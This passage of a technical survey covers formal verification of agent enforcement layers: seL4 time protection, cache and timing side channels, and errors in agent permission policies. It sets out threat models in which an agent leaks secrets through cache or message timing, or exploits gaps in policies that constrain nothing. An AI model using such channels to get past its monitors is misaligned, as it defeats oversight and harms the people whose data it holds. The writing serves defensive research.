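But flushing takes longer when the last program changed more of the data in the cache, because the processor first has to copy the changes back to memory. The next program could learn something about the last one from how late it starts. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed, long enough for the slowest flush. Ge and colleagues set this time to about 60 microseconds. Most of their benchmark programs slowed down by less than 2% with a partitioned cache, and the waiting added less than 1%.

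These measures closed most of the tested channels. On the Intel processor, one cache still leaked about 0.05 bits per observation. Switching off the prefetcher, which loads data before a program needs it, reduced the leak to 0.006 bits.

To confine a malicious program, Ge and colleagues also required that only one partition run at any time, even on a processor with several cores. Programs that run simultaneously can signal to each other through their use of the connection to memory, and the researchers thought current hardware probably couldn't prevent this. On a server with dozens of cores, this requirement reduces performance much more than a 2% slowdown would.

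### The missing hardware and the RISC-V work

The Intel processor had no instruction that flushed only the innermost caches, so Ge and colleagues had to overwrite them with other data. This works reliably only if software knows which entries the processor will replace. Sison reports that the Intel and ARM processors in this line of work had no way to flush many of the components inside the core, and in some cases no way to switch them off. These processors also had no hardware support for waiting until a fixed time. The seL4 researchers conclude in Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection aka Timing Channel Prevention* that complete time protection isn't possible on present hardware.

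RISC-V is an open processor design that anyone may extend. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source RISC-V core. It flushes the core and then waits until a set time. They tried three versions and compared them with a defence that used only existing instructions. The table shows the leak through one data cache, in thousandths of a bit per observation:

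| Defence | Measured leak | More than noise would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,629 | Yes |
| Existing instructions only | 1,165 | Yes |
| Flush the main caches and predictors | 10.7 | Yes |
| Also flush smaller components found by hand | 248.4 | Yes, but only in some runs |
| Reset everything except what programs need to keep | 21.9 | No |

The last figure is higher than 10.7, but noise alone could have produced up to 27.8 in that experiment.

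The two versions that flushed a list of components both failed. The first list left out, among other things, the random-number generator that determines which cache entry to replace. The second included it, but the components didn't all reset at the same moment, so information could pass from one that had not yet reset to one that had. The third version resets everything except what its designers list. Operators should prefer a list of permitted tools to a list of forbidden ones for the same reason.

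Padding was just as important. Without it, the time fence.t took revealed about 7.3 bits per observation, close to the maximum of 8; padding reduced the leak to within the noise. Wistoff and colleagues estimate the slowdown at about 2%. Their results apply to two programs sharing one simple core. They did not consider leaks between cores or through power consumption, and they used an unverified version of seL4.

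Sison's group now works with a RISC-V platform that also has a flexible outer cache. The operating system can divide this cache into partitions of different sizes and flush each one separately. According to Trustworthy Systems, a RISC-V task group is considering fence.t for the standard instruction set, and a partner company will verify its hardware implementation.

### Where the proof stood in September 2026

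Heiser, Klein and Murray argued that time protection is provable if the hardware meets a contract, a precise description of what software may rely on. The proof need not mention time. If the kernel uses only a partition's own memory addresses while working for that partition, it can change only that partition's share of the divided caches, and under the contract, flushing and padding handle everything else. The proof has to show where the kernel reads and writes, which is the kind of fact that seL4's existing methods handle well. Buckley and colleagues also build on the fixed timetable in seL4's existing secrecy proofs so that they can reuse those proofs.

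*Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes the team's original plan and why they abandoned it. They added a running record of every address the kernel had touched to seL4's abstract specification, and intended to prove that the record never included an address outside the current partition. But many existing proofs rely on steps that change nothing, and now the record changed more than 125 times. After the team had repaired some of the proofs, more than 685 were still broken, and they expected more to break at the lower levels.

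The second difficulty was that the C code uses addresses that the abstract specification never mentions, so a result about the specification's record didn't automatically cover the code. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) lists this problem and the problem of making the address checks practical for the whole C program.

The new plan replaces the record with an invariant that the kernel's references to objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses. In September 2026, the team was still proving this invariant for the abstract specification and had yet to extend the proof to the C code, so no version of seL4 had a finished proof of time protection. Part of the delay was financial, because work stopped when an Australian grant ran out and resumed only after new German funding in 2025.

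Once complete, these proofs will cover only partitions that don't communicate at all. An agent has to send requests to its enforcement layer, so an operator would need a later stage of the project, which allows information to flow in one direction but not back. Preventing the flow back is difficult because even reading shared memory can change what is in the cache. If one program leaves documents in shared memory for another, the first may be able to tell which parts the second read. Copying the data between separate areas of memory removed this leak in tests, but added 19% to 34% overhead per page of memory. Sison's group hopes to do better with the new RISC-V cache.

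### Constant-time code

Programmers can also try to prevent timing leaks in their own code. Cryptographic libraries use constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on the secret. This technique relies on a leakage model, which lists everything an observer might learn about a running program. Constant-time code reveals nothing about the secret if the list is complete.

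Cock and colleagues tested a constant-time fix for a known leak in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An attacker used a server's response time to guess which of two encrypted messages it had received. Without any leak, the attacker would be right 50% of the time. With the fix, an attacker on a neighbouring machine was still right 62% of the time after one observation. When the researchers instead used seL4 to delay the unpatched version's replies until a set time, the figure fell to 57%, and the replies arrived sooner than with the fix.

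More recent attacks used processor features that the usual leakage model leaves out. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) studied Intel and AMD processors that adjust their clock speed to how much power they use. Power use depends slightly on the data, so the same number of cycles can take longer for one secret than for another. For example, a million cycles take 333 microseconds at 3.0 gigahertz and 345 at 2.9. The researchers timed a server's replies and recovered keys from constant-time code for SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers.

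Intel and AMD responded with advice for programmers but did not change how their processors set the clock speed. Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their SIKE code to avoid the calculations that revealed the key. Operators can also switch off the faster clock speeds, but this slows everything else.

*GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines a prefetcher in Apple's M-series processors that checks the data in memory. If a value looks like a memory address, the prefetcher may load whatever is stored there. Constant-time code never uses a secret as an address, but the prefetcher may, and the effect on the cache is measurable. The researchers recovered keys from constant-time implementations of four cryptographic algorithms by running their own program on the same machine. On the M3, software can switch the prefetcher off while handling secrets. The M1 and M2 have no such switch, so programmers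 have to change their code or move the work to the slower cores, where the prefetcher is inactive.

Time protection would probably help against GoFetch, because a partitioned cache keeps the effects of one program's prefetching away from other programs. Nobody has to know how the prefetcher works, which is an advantage over constant-time code. Time protection would help less against Hertzbleed, because flushing the caches doesn't reset a processor's temperature or power budget, and an outsider who times a server's replies shares no cache with the server. The hardware contract would also have to cover clock speed.

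### How much this matters for an agent

The answer depends mostly on whether the agent can run its own machine code on hardware that also handles secrets.

| | Agent runs its own code beside secrets | Agent sends only typed tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Control over cache and memory | Direct | Only through the code of its tools |
| Clock | The cycle counter or its own progress | Whatever times the tools report |
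| Possible observations | Hundreds per second | Perhaps one every few seconds |
| Measured leaks | 25 to 2,400 bits per second on one chip running seL4 | No comparable measurements |

For the first agent, premise 5 is false for secrecy on ordinary processors. At 2,400 bits per second, a program could leak more than 8 megabytes in an eight-hour day. Even at 25 bits per second, it could leak 90 kilobytes, enough for a long report or hundreds of keys. The agent could send secrets it has read to an accomplice in another partition. It could also act as the receiver, without an accomplice, and extract keys that another program leaks unintentionally, as in GoFetch. A coding agent running on a laptop that holds the developer's passwords and keys is in this position.

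The second agent can't fill a cache to a chosen level or count clock cycles. Between two of its calls, the machine that runs the tools executes millions of unrelated instructions. Nobody has proved that this agent has no hardware channel, but any such channel is probably very slow. Rowhammer is also much less concerning, because it requires rapid, repeated access to particular parts of memory.

Typed calls still allow a simpler timing channel, which needs no unusual hardware. The earlier limit of 4.1 bits a day, for an agent that may propose one of 16 meeting times to Bob, holds only if Bob learns nothing from when the message arrives. If he does, and the agent may send its message in any minute of an eight-hour day, there are 16 × 480 + 1 = 7,681 possible outcomes, including no message, and the limit rises to 12.9 bits a day.

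The enforcement layer can close the timing channel by sending all approved messages at a fixed time, such as noon. Cock and colleagues used the same idea for replies from an OpenSSL server. Distance and network delays do not reliably hide the timing. Over a 12,000-kilometre connection between Sydney and Oregon, a single timing observation of the vulnerable OpenSSL version still gave the right answer more than 60% of the time.

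If an agent has to run its own code, the isolated machine recommended earlier for command shells should be a separate physical one, so that the agent shares no cache or memory chips with the enforcement layer and its keys. This works on today's processors and doesn't depend on the unfinished proof, but it costs more than running many agents on one server. Services the agent can reach over the network still have to reply at times that don't depend on secrets.

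These measures do little to protect secrets the agent has read if it may also write freely to outsiders. Ge and colleagues make a similar point about cloud computing, where customers' virtual machines can communicate with the outside world anyway. The researchers therefore try to stop a virtual machine from spying on its neighbours, but not from deliberately leaking its own data. The 110 bits per second that an agent can send as free text is more than four times the rate Cock and colleagues measured through the partitioned cache of the Exynos4412.

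## When the policy does not say what people meant

Premise 6 is that the policy matches what people want. No proof can establish this, because a proof relates formal statements to each other, and people usually express what they want in ordinary language. Lahiri points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) that a machine can check a program against a specification, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches the user's intent.

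Policy errors are also hard to notice because the enforcement layer works exactly as proved, the agent doesn't have to break anything, and the log shows only permitted actions.

### Three ways to get a policy wrong

A policy can lack a rule it needs. For example, the original Agenra policy for the report task omitted the rule that the body must come from Sanitize, so an agent could send Alice any public text, including text an attacker had written. Shivakumar and colleagues ran their trials with live agents before they added this rule. No attack in those trials exploited the gap, but when they replayed the recorded calls, the old policy allowed five calls that the new rule refuses.

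The new rule still leaves a gap because it checks that Sanitize produced the body but not what went into Sanitize. An agent can run untrusted outside content through Sanitize and send the result to Alice. Doing so also uses up the task's only permission to run Sanitize. Requiring Sanitize's input to come from Read closes this gap and still allows all six legitimate orders of the steps. The proofs revealed neither gap because they take the policy as given.

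A policy can also check the wrong condition. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band download her new album. A policy that checks only whether a user has the role "band member" lets the members of any band download it. The policy should check whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. Under the faulty policy, an agent that shares tracks could give the album to a rival band. No later check would catch this, because those checks use the same roles.

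Finally, a rule can hold because it constrains nothing. Suppose a policy requires every payment in the agent's payment record to be below $1,000. If the payment tool writes to a different record, the record the policy checks stays empty and the rule always holds, however much the agent pays.

### Errors in the specifications of verified systems

Experts make these mistakes too. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined the specifications of six real systems written in Dafny and found ten errors, at least one in each. The systems' developers confirmed all ten.

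For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

One of the six systems is an encryption library from Amazon. Its specification constrained the output so little that an encryption function could return a single zero byte for every message and still pass verification. The library's code appeared correct, but the proof did not ensure that a later version would be. The specification of a verified file server allowed a version that always returns an error for some kinds of request, much like an enforcement layer that refuses everything.

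The specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in a blockchain network agree even if some of them are malicious, contained three errors that masked one another. It placed an unjustified restriction on malicious participants and was too permissive in two other respects. When Goldweber and colleagues removed the restriction, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a concrete violation. A proof about an opaque agent could fail in the same way if its model of the agent accidentally excluded some actions.

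The researchers found the errors in three ways. Five of the ten came from an automatic check that flags functions whose specification leaves the output partly or wholly unrestricted. Three more came from small proofs about concrete cases, such as what the sorting program should return for one particular list. The remaining two came from making a specification slightly stricter and running the proof again. If the code still passes, the original specification permits something the code never does, and a person has to decide whether it should. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that introduces bugs into the program instead. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be too weak.

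Developers of an enforcement layer could easily use these methods, for example by deleting the check on recipients and seeing whether the proof still succeeds. But comparing a specification with its code reveals only differences between them, so it won't reveal a rule that both omit, such as the requirement that the body come from Sanitize.

### What the Wi-Fi proof left out

A proof can be correct without establishing the property people rely on. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved several properties of this handshake, including that the key stays secret and that each side knows it is talking to the other. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that let someone within radio range decrypt some of the traffic.

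The encryption is safe only if a device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. In the KRACK attack, devices could be made to reinstall a key they were already using, which reset the packet numbers. The attack violated neither of the proven properties, because the attacker never learned the key and neither side was mistaken about the other's identity. The proof had not modelled when a device installs the key.

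People wanted their traffic to stay private, but the proof established only that the key stays secret. Privacy also required a rule against reusing packet numbers, which was missing. Manufacturers issued updates that stop devices from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a proof for the corrected protocol, using a more detailed model that includes key installation and packet numbers.

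An enforcement layer would have a similar gap if reloading its policy reset the count of messages sent. "At most one message per loaded policy" would still be true, but Alice could receive several.

### A safety condition that monitored nothing

Moon and Varshney, who had language models write their specifications for PocketFlow, also tested how much those models should see. A language model that can read the code might write a safety condition that just describes what the code does, and that condition would be true even if the code were unsafe. In their standard set-up, the language model that writes the condition therefore sees only a description of the interface and a fixed template of properties. A later step uses the code to build the detailed model but can't weaken the condition.

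Each of their two example agents went through the procedure once with this restriction and once without it. Every specification had to pass three checks before the final proof. Dafny had to accept its form. The proof had to fail after they removed most of its content, and it had to fail again after a language model inserted a plausible error. All four runs passed these checks and the final proof, but the resulting safety conditions differed:

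| Agent | Generator could not see the code | Generator could see the code |
|---|---|---|
| Reads files; the template fits | A condition that restricts the agent | A condition that restricts the agent, with some details taken from the code |
| Retrieves documents to answer questions; the template does not fit | A condition that restricts the agent, using a template field as a stand-in | A condition about a field that is always empty |

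The template had no field for the second agent's actions. The generator that couldn't see the code used an existing field to represent them. The generator that could see the code recognised the mismatch and left the field empty, so the safety condition was true whatever the agent did. The checks missed this because they altered the part of the proof about the framework's general behaviour, not the safety conclusions that follow from it.

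Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each safety condition applies to something that can occur. This would also catch the payment rule with the empty record. Four runs are too few to estimate how often such errors happen, but they show that a specification can pass deliberate tests for emptiness and still monitor nothing. The stand-in field also makes the policy harder to review, because reviewers have to know what the field now represents.

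### Permissions that agents use up

Even a correct policy needs changes, and each change can introduce an error. Shivakumar and colleagues designed Agenra mainly to check changes to permissions that have a limited number of uses.

An Agenra policy contains two ordered lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application, and every action needs a permission from both. For each list, the Lean core counts the action against the first permission that matches it and still has uses left. Shivakumar and colleagues proved theorems about the functions that actually run, rather than about a separate model of the core.

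Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The policy is a list with one permission for B, followed by one for A. Someone could widen the permission for B to cover either file, or add another permission for A at the end.

| The agent deletes | Original policy | First permission widened to A or B | Second permission for A added |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
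| A, then B | Allowed | B refused | Allowed |
| A, then A again | Second refused | Allowed | Allowed |

The widened policy covers every action the original covers, yet it breaks a legitimate task. Deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the permission that remains doesn't cover B. The change also lets the agent delete A twice, which the original policy was supposed to prevent.

No method of choosing permissions can solve this in general. Suppose one permission allows the agent to delete A or B, another allows it to delete A or C, and each can be used once. When the agent asks to delete A, the monitor has to use one of the permissions before the agent makes its next request. If it uses the first, it will have to refuse a later request to delete B, and if it uses the second, it will have to refuse one to delete C. Barth and Mitchell proved this in 2006 for digital media licences, and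 Shivakumar and colleagues have checked the result in Lean.

By definition, a revision preserves legitimate workflows if the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allows, provided the tools return the same results. To prove this, the checker needs a relation between the old and new counts of remaining uses. The relation must hold at the start. Whenever the relation holds and the old policy has enough uses left for an action, the new policy must also have enough, and the relation must still hold afterwards. By induction, the new policy then allows every sequence that the old one allows, however long.

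If a revision only increases quotas, a suitable relation is "each permission has at least as many uses left under the new policy". Adding permissions at the end and reordering permissions that never cover the same action are also safe in this sense. For other revisions, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it, so nobody has to trust the proposal.

Shivakumar and colleagues tried the checks on 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of the permissions in a four-permission policy. A separate program explored every possible run and found that 21 revisions preserve all legitimate workflows. The rules for simple changes certified 16 of these, and proposed relations certified the other five. Neither method certified any of the 30 revisions that lose a workflow, and replaying the lost workflows confirmed each loss. The researchers wrote the revisions themselves, so the results don't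 show how many real changes the checks could certify. The checks also certified one change from a real application, which raised an agent's message quota from five to ten, but that application gives back a use when a message fails and resets the quota after a time, and the Agenra model does neither.

A certified revision can still be unsafe. In the deletion example, adding a second permission for A preserves every old task but also allows the forbidden double deletion. In the report example, allowing two address lookups instead of one preserves every task and lets the agent check Alice's address again. Allowing two emails instead of one also preserves every task, but lets the agent email her twice.

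Agenra therefore has another tool that explores every run up to a chosen length, looking for forbidden actions and useful results. In the report example, the tool found no forbidden message within four or five events, but only because the agent can't finish the task in so few events. Agenra labels such a result "vacuous" instead of "safe". With six events, the tool found a successful delivery and no violation. With eight, it visited about 12.3 million states in roughly two and a half minutes. The number of states grows so quickly with run length that the method is limited to short tasks.

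This tool checks only for forbidden actions people have described. Shivakumar and colleagues also made 67 small, systematic changes to policies. For 31 of them, the analysis gave the same answers as before about whether a forbidden run exists and whether a useful one does.

### Policies written from plain-language requests

Agents receive many different tasks, and few users will write a formal policy for each. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel". A policy for this request has to specify how much the agent may spend, whether it may buy a nonrefundable ticket, and who may see the user's identity documents, but the request specifies none of these.

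According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, systems that translate such requests into policies usually use a language model and don't check the result. The paper proposes that a translation is correct if, in every state the system can reach, the policy allows exactly the actions that the request allows. This standard is clear, but a request often doesn't determine whether some actions are allowed.

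Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested how well models write policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, from 375 requirements, each with a description of the application. One requirement lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours and only for approved invoices. Requests from the corporate network don't need an approved invoice, but the time limit still applies to them. A plausible translation puts this exception in a separate rule that removes both restrictions instead of only the one about invoices, so managers on the corporate network can issue payments at midnight.

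Hidden checks determined whether each policy was correct. Some described requests the policy had to allow, and others limited what it could allow. A solver compared the policy with these checks for every possible request, not just a few examples. The table also includes a test by Vatsa and colleagues on 200 other requirements, in which a policy counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as a reference policy.

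| Test | Policy writer | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Small open model trained with the solver's feedback | 47% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | GPT-6-Luna alone | 66% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | GPT-6-Luna with AutoCedar | 89% |

The two tests use different requirements and standards, so their percentages aren't comparable. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar in at least 97% of cases, so nearly all their errors were in meaning. The models had one attempt and no feedback. Some apparent errors may come from the hidden checks, which AutoCedar generated.

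AutoCedar splits a requirement into small statements and submits each one to a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, for approval. If the requirement doesn't specify whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the reviewer decides that too. From the approved statements, AutoCedar calculates the least the policy must allow and the most it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and a solver either certifies that it stays within these limits or returns a request that the policy handles wrongly. For example, when the researchers deleted the rule against downloading embargoed tracks, the solver returned a request from the album's producer to download one.

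AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed its checks. Nineteen of them, about one in ten, were still wrong because the calculated limits were wrong. In 17 of those, the limits required the policy to allow requests that the reference policy refuses. So AutoCedar largely removed errors in writing the policy, but a policy could still pass its checks while enforcing the wrong rules. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

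### How much a task's policy leaves open

A policy can also allow much more than a task needs without any attack revealing it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this by checking whether defences would allow calls that the agent never made. It used 10,471 tests generated from the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. Each test presents one call at one point in a task and records whether the task needs it.

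In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which should rise from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent, in which a model writes a list of permitted calls for each task, allowed the correct change but also allowed changes to 12,000, 0 and 0.01. AC4A, another system with model-written policies, did the same with one model and refused the correct change with another. AC4A's model writes the policy without the correct amount, because the agent hasn't read the notice yet.

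The overall score gives more weight to more harmful calls. Reading something unnecessary counts as 1, while an irreversible action that affects money or other people counts as 27. If a policy refuses one unneeded transfer but allows three unneeded reads, it leaves open 3 out of 30, or 10%. The results below use Claude Sonnet 5 to write the policies:

| Policy | Unneeded permission left open | Needed calls allowed |
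|---|---|---|
| Lists only the names of the tools the task needs | 36% | 100% |
| Progent | 10% | 90% |
| AC4A | 11% | 72% |
| Lists the exact calls in the benchmark's solution | 0.2% | 91% |

The model-written policies are much tighter than a list of tool names, but they still allow far more than the task requires. They also vary between runs. AC4A left between 9.6% and 13.6% open in three runs on identical input. The benchmark's own tests confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest follow from rules Sharma and colleagues wrote, so small differences between systems mean little.

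For an opaque agent, it also matters which model writes the policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns of a circularity when a model writes the policy that governs it, since a manipulated prompt could then give the agent more power. Using a separate model that sees only the user's request avoids this particular risk. A person could approve the policy before the agent starts, but they would have to notice mistakes like the one in the payment rule.

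### Deriving rules from possible harms

Another way to find missing rules is to start with what could go wrong. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use on aircraft and autonomous vehicles to find harm that arises when parts of a system interact, even if each part works correctly.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment overlaps with a work meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and emails Bob, giving the appointment as the reason. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool worked correctly.

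The developers begin the analysis by identifying everyone the agent affects, including people like Bob who don't use it. They list what each person values and how the person could lose it. For example, the user values privacy, which would be lost if private information were disclosed, and other people at a meeting value timely notice, which would be lost if a notification came late. The developers then work out which system behaviour could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent it.

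The last step turns the requirements into rules a program can check. One rule forbids sharing an event's details, or anything derived from them, with anyone who isn't attending. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so the email to him can't include its title. The layer doesn't have to recognise medical information to enforce this. A second rule requires an email to every participant after each change to an event.

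These rules can conflict. The agent chose the meeting's new time because of the private appointment, so the new time is derived from private information. A strict enforcement layer would block the email that the second rule requires. Doshi and colleagues let the user confirm such releases, so the user explicitly decides whether to declassify the information. The second rule also requires the agent to act, which a monitor can't guarantee by refusing requests.

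Doshi and colleagues modelled the example in Alloy, a tool that checks every run of a model up to a fixed size. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a run in which private data goes into an email. With the rules and confirmations, it found no such run, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. The team had not yet built a layer that enforces the rules on real agents. The method gives developers a systematic way to look for missing rules, but it can't show that they have thought of every loss.

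Developers may also use a language model for the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that such a tool is relevant to safety, and applies STPA to it. This is sensible, because developers may never write a rule for a hazard that the tool misses.

### Can people specify harm itself?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious approach, in which AI systems have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. In principle, such a system could rule out harmful outcomes directly. For instance, instead of listing who may receive a report, a policy could forbid any action that would probably bring the report to a competitor. The world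 model would then have to predict whether Alice will forward the report.

Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He argued that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately enough for strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues make their guarantee relative to the world model, which can include uncertainty. This answers the charge that they confuse the model with the world, but it doesn't provide an accurate model of how people will react to a message.

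Later work on agents has mostly narrowed the problem. Moon and Varshney cite Dalrymple and colleagues on how much labour formal specifications and proofs require, and use language models to reduce it. But their policies cover only typed actions and do not define harm. Doshi and colleagues focus on single-task agents because they think it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

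Dickson's objection is much weaker against these narrower policies. An account number or an amount in a payment request is already a symbol, so a rule about it needs no model of the physical world. But the rule is only a proxy for preventing the harm people care about, just as the secrecy of the Wi-Fi key was a proxy for the privacy of the traffic.

Some harms lie between these extremes. In the payroll example, Alice worked out a former colleague's salary by subtracting one approved total from another. The rule "No recipient can calculate an individual's salary from the totals they have received" describes that harm directly, and a program can check it if it keeps a record of earlier summaries. The rule still needs a small world model, because Alice may already know some salaries from another source. If she knows nine of the ten salaries in the March summary, she can work out the tenth from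 that total alone.
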